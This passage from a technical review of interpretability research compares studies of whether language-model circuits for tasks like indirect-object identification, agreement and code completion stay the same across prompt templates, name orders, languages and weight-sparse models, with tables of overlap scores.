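| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

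The circuit from the "teachers" prompt worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt, but the reverse transfer failed, with a negative score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transferred circuit pushed the answer in the wrong direction, but the negative score alone doesn't show this. Edges outside the circuit keep their corrupted activations, so a circuit that carried no useful information would leave the model with its answer to the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form. That would probably also produce a negative score. One pair of prompts is also weak evidence of how often transfer fails.

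A circuit can still work when the prompt format changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this in Pythia-160m by removing the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts. Circuits for the long and short versions overlapped by 0.539. The circuit for long prompts still had 88.9% accuracy on short ones, compared with 92.4% on long ones.

### Two name orders in the IOI task

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found that circuits depend on the template, using ACC++, a method that needs no corrupted prompt. ACC++ explains why a head attends from one token to another. It splits each earlier component's output into the directions that the head's query-key comparison responds to, and treats each pair of a component and a direction as a possible signal. It removes the most influential signals until the attention falls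 below a threshold, records the removed signals as edges, and then repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits formed two clear clusters according to the order of the names. One cluster was for sentences where the indirect object comes first ("Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave"), and the other was for sentences where it comes second ("Jack and Kelly … Jack gave"). The rest of the wording made little difference. But in Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording.

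Name mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters, but the signals it receives in one are nearly unrelated or opposed to those it receives in the other, with a negative cosine similarity between the two sets. Descriptions written by a language model suggest that several heads mark the indirect object as the second item of a pair when it comes second, and that the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. Franco and colleagues treat these descriptions as suggestive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their statistical test for having a consistent meaning.

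Franco and colleagues conclude that the two name orders use different upstream mechanisms. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Changing the name order reverses the S-inhibition heads' position signal, so opposite inputs could be two values of one signal, used by a single mechanism. The circuits must also differ in other ways, because the clustering ignores sign when it compares edges and directions. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit for one name order works on the other, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes. Their result does show that a shared head is not enough to conclude that two circuits perform the same computation.

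Circuits showed a similar mixture across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components. They grouped first by name order and then by language, and the Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed.

### Why paraphrasing looks mild in one study and drastic in another

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits for paraphrased prompts, while Wu and colleagues found almost none between circuits for some templates. These results probably differ mainly because the first comes from comparing circuits based on whole datasets and the second from comparing circuits for single prompts.

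Suppose half the prompts in a task rely on edges A and B, and the other half on C and D. Circuits for two prompts from different halves share no edges. But all four edges have about the same average score in any balanced dataset, so circuits built from the average scores of two such datasets can be identical. High overlap between these pooled circuits shows that the average is stable, but the model may still handle different prompts in different ways.

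The studies also covered different sentences. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase prompts for the agreement task, where Wu and colleagues report the sharpest division. Circuit size may matter as well. Many of the Llama circuits in the study by Méloux and colleagues contained only a few of the strongest edges, which many templates may share even if they don't share weaker ones. Wu and colleagues used much larger circuits, with 6,000 edges for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and even these did not bring the average error below 20%.

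Wu and colleagues argue that, because circuits depend on the template and people can phrase a task in countless ways, it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task or to predict how changing a known circuit will affect sentences of a new form. The warning about prediction is sensible for anyone who intervenes on a circuit after testing only a few templates. But the overlap figures are not enough to support the claim about a comprehensive circuit, because circuits that share few edges may still be interchangeable. Testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how many separate circuits the task needs.

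### Do sparse models use one circuit for all templates?

One possible remedy is to train models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that such models use smaller circuits for a task, which might mean they merge the circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on models from that study, which were trained on computer code. They used two tasks, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it and predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

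| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, larger version | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.03, so the templates share a good deal. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap. But on the quotation task, even the sparsest model had less overlap than the dense one. The overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose with sparsity, by about as much as the overlap between templates of the quotation task. A model with fewer nonzero weights may have to reuse neurons for unrelated jobs, which would increase overlap without merging any mechanisms.
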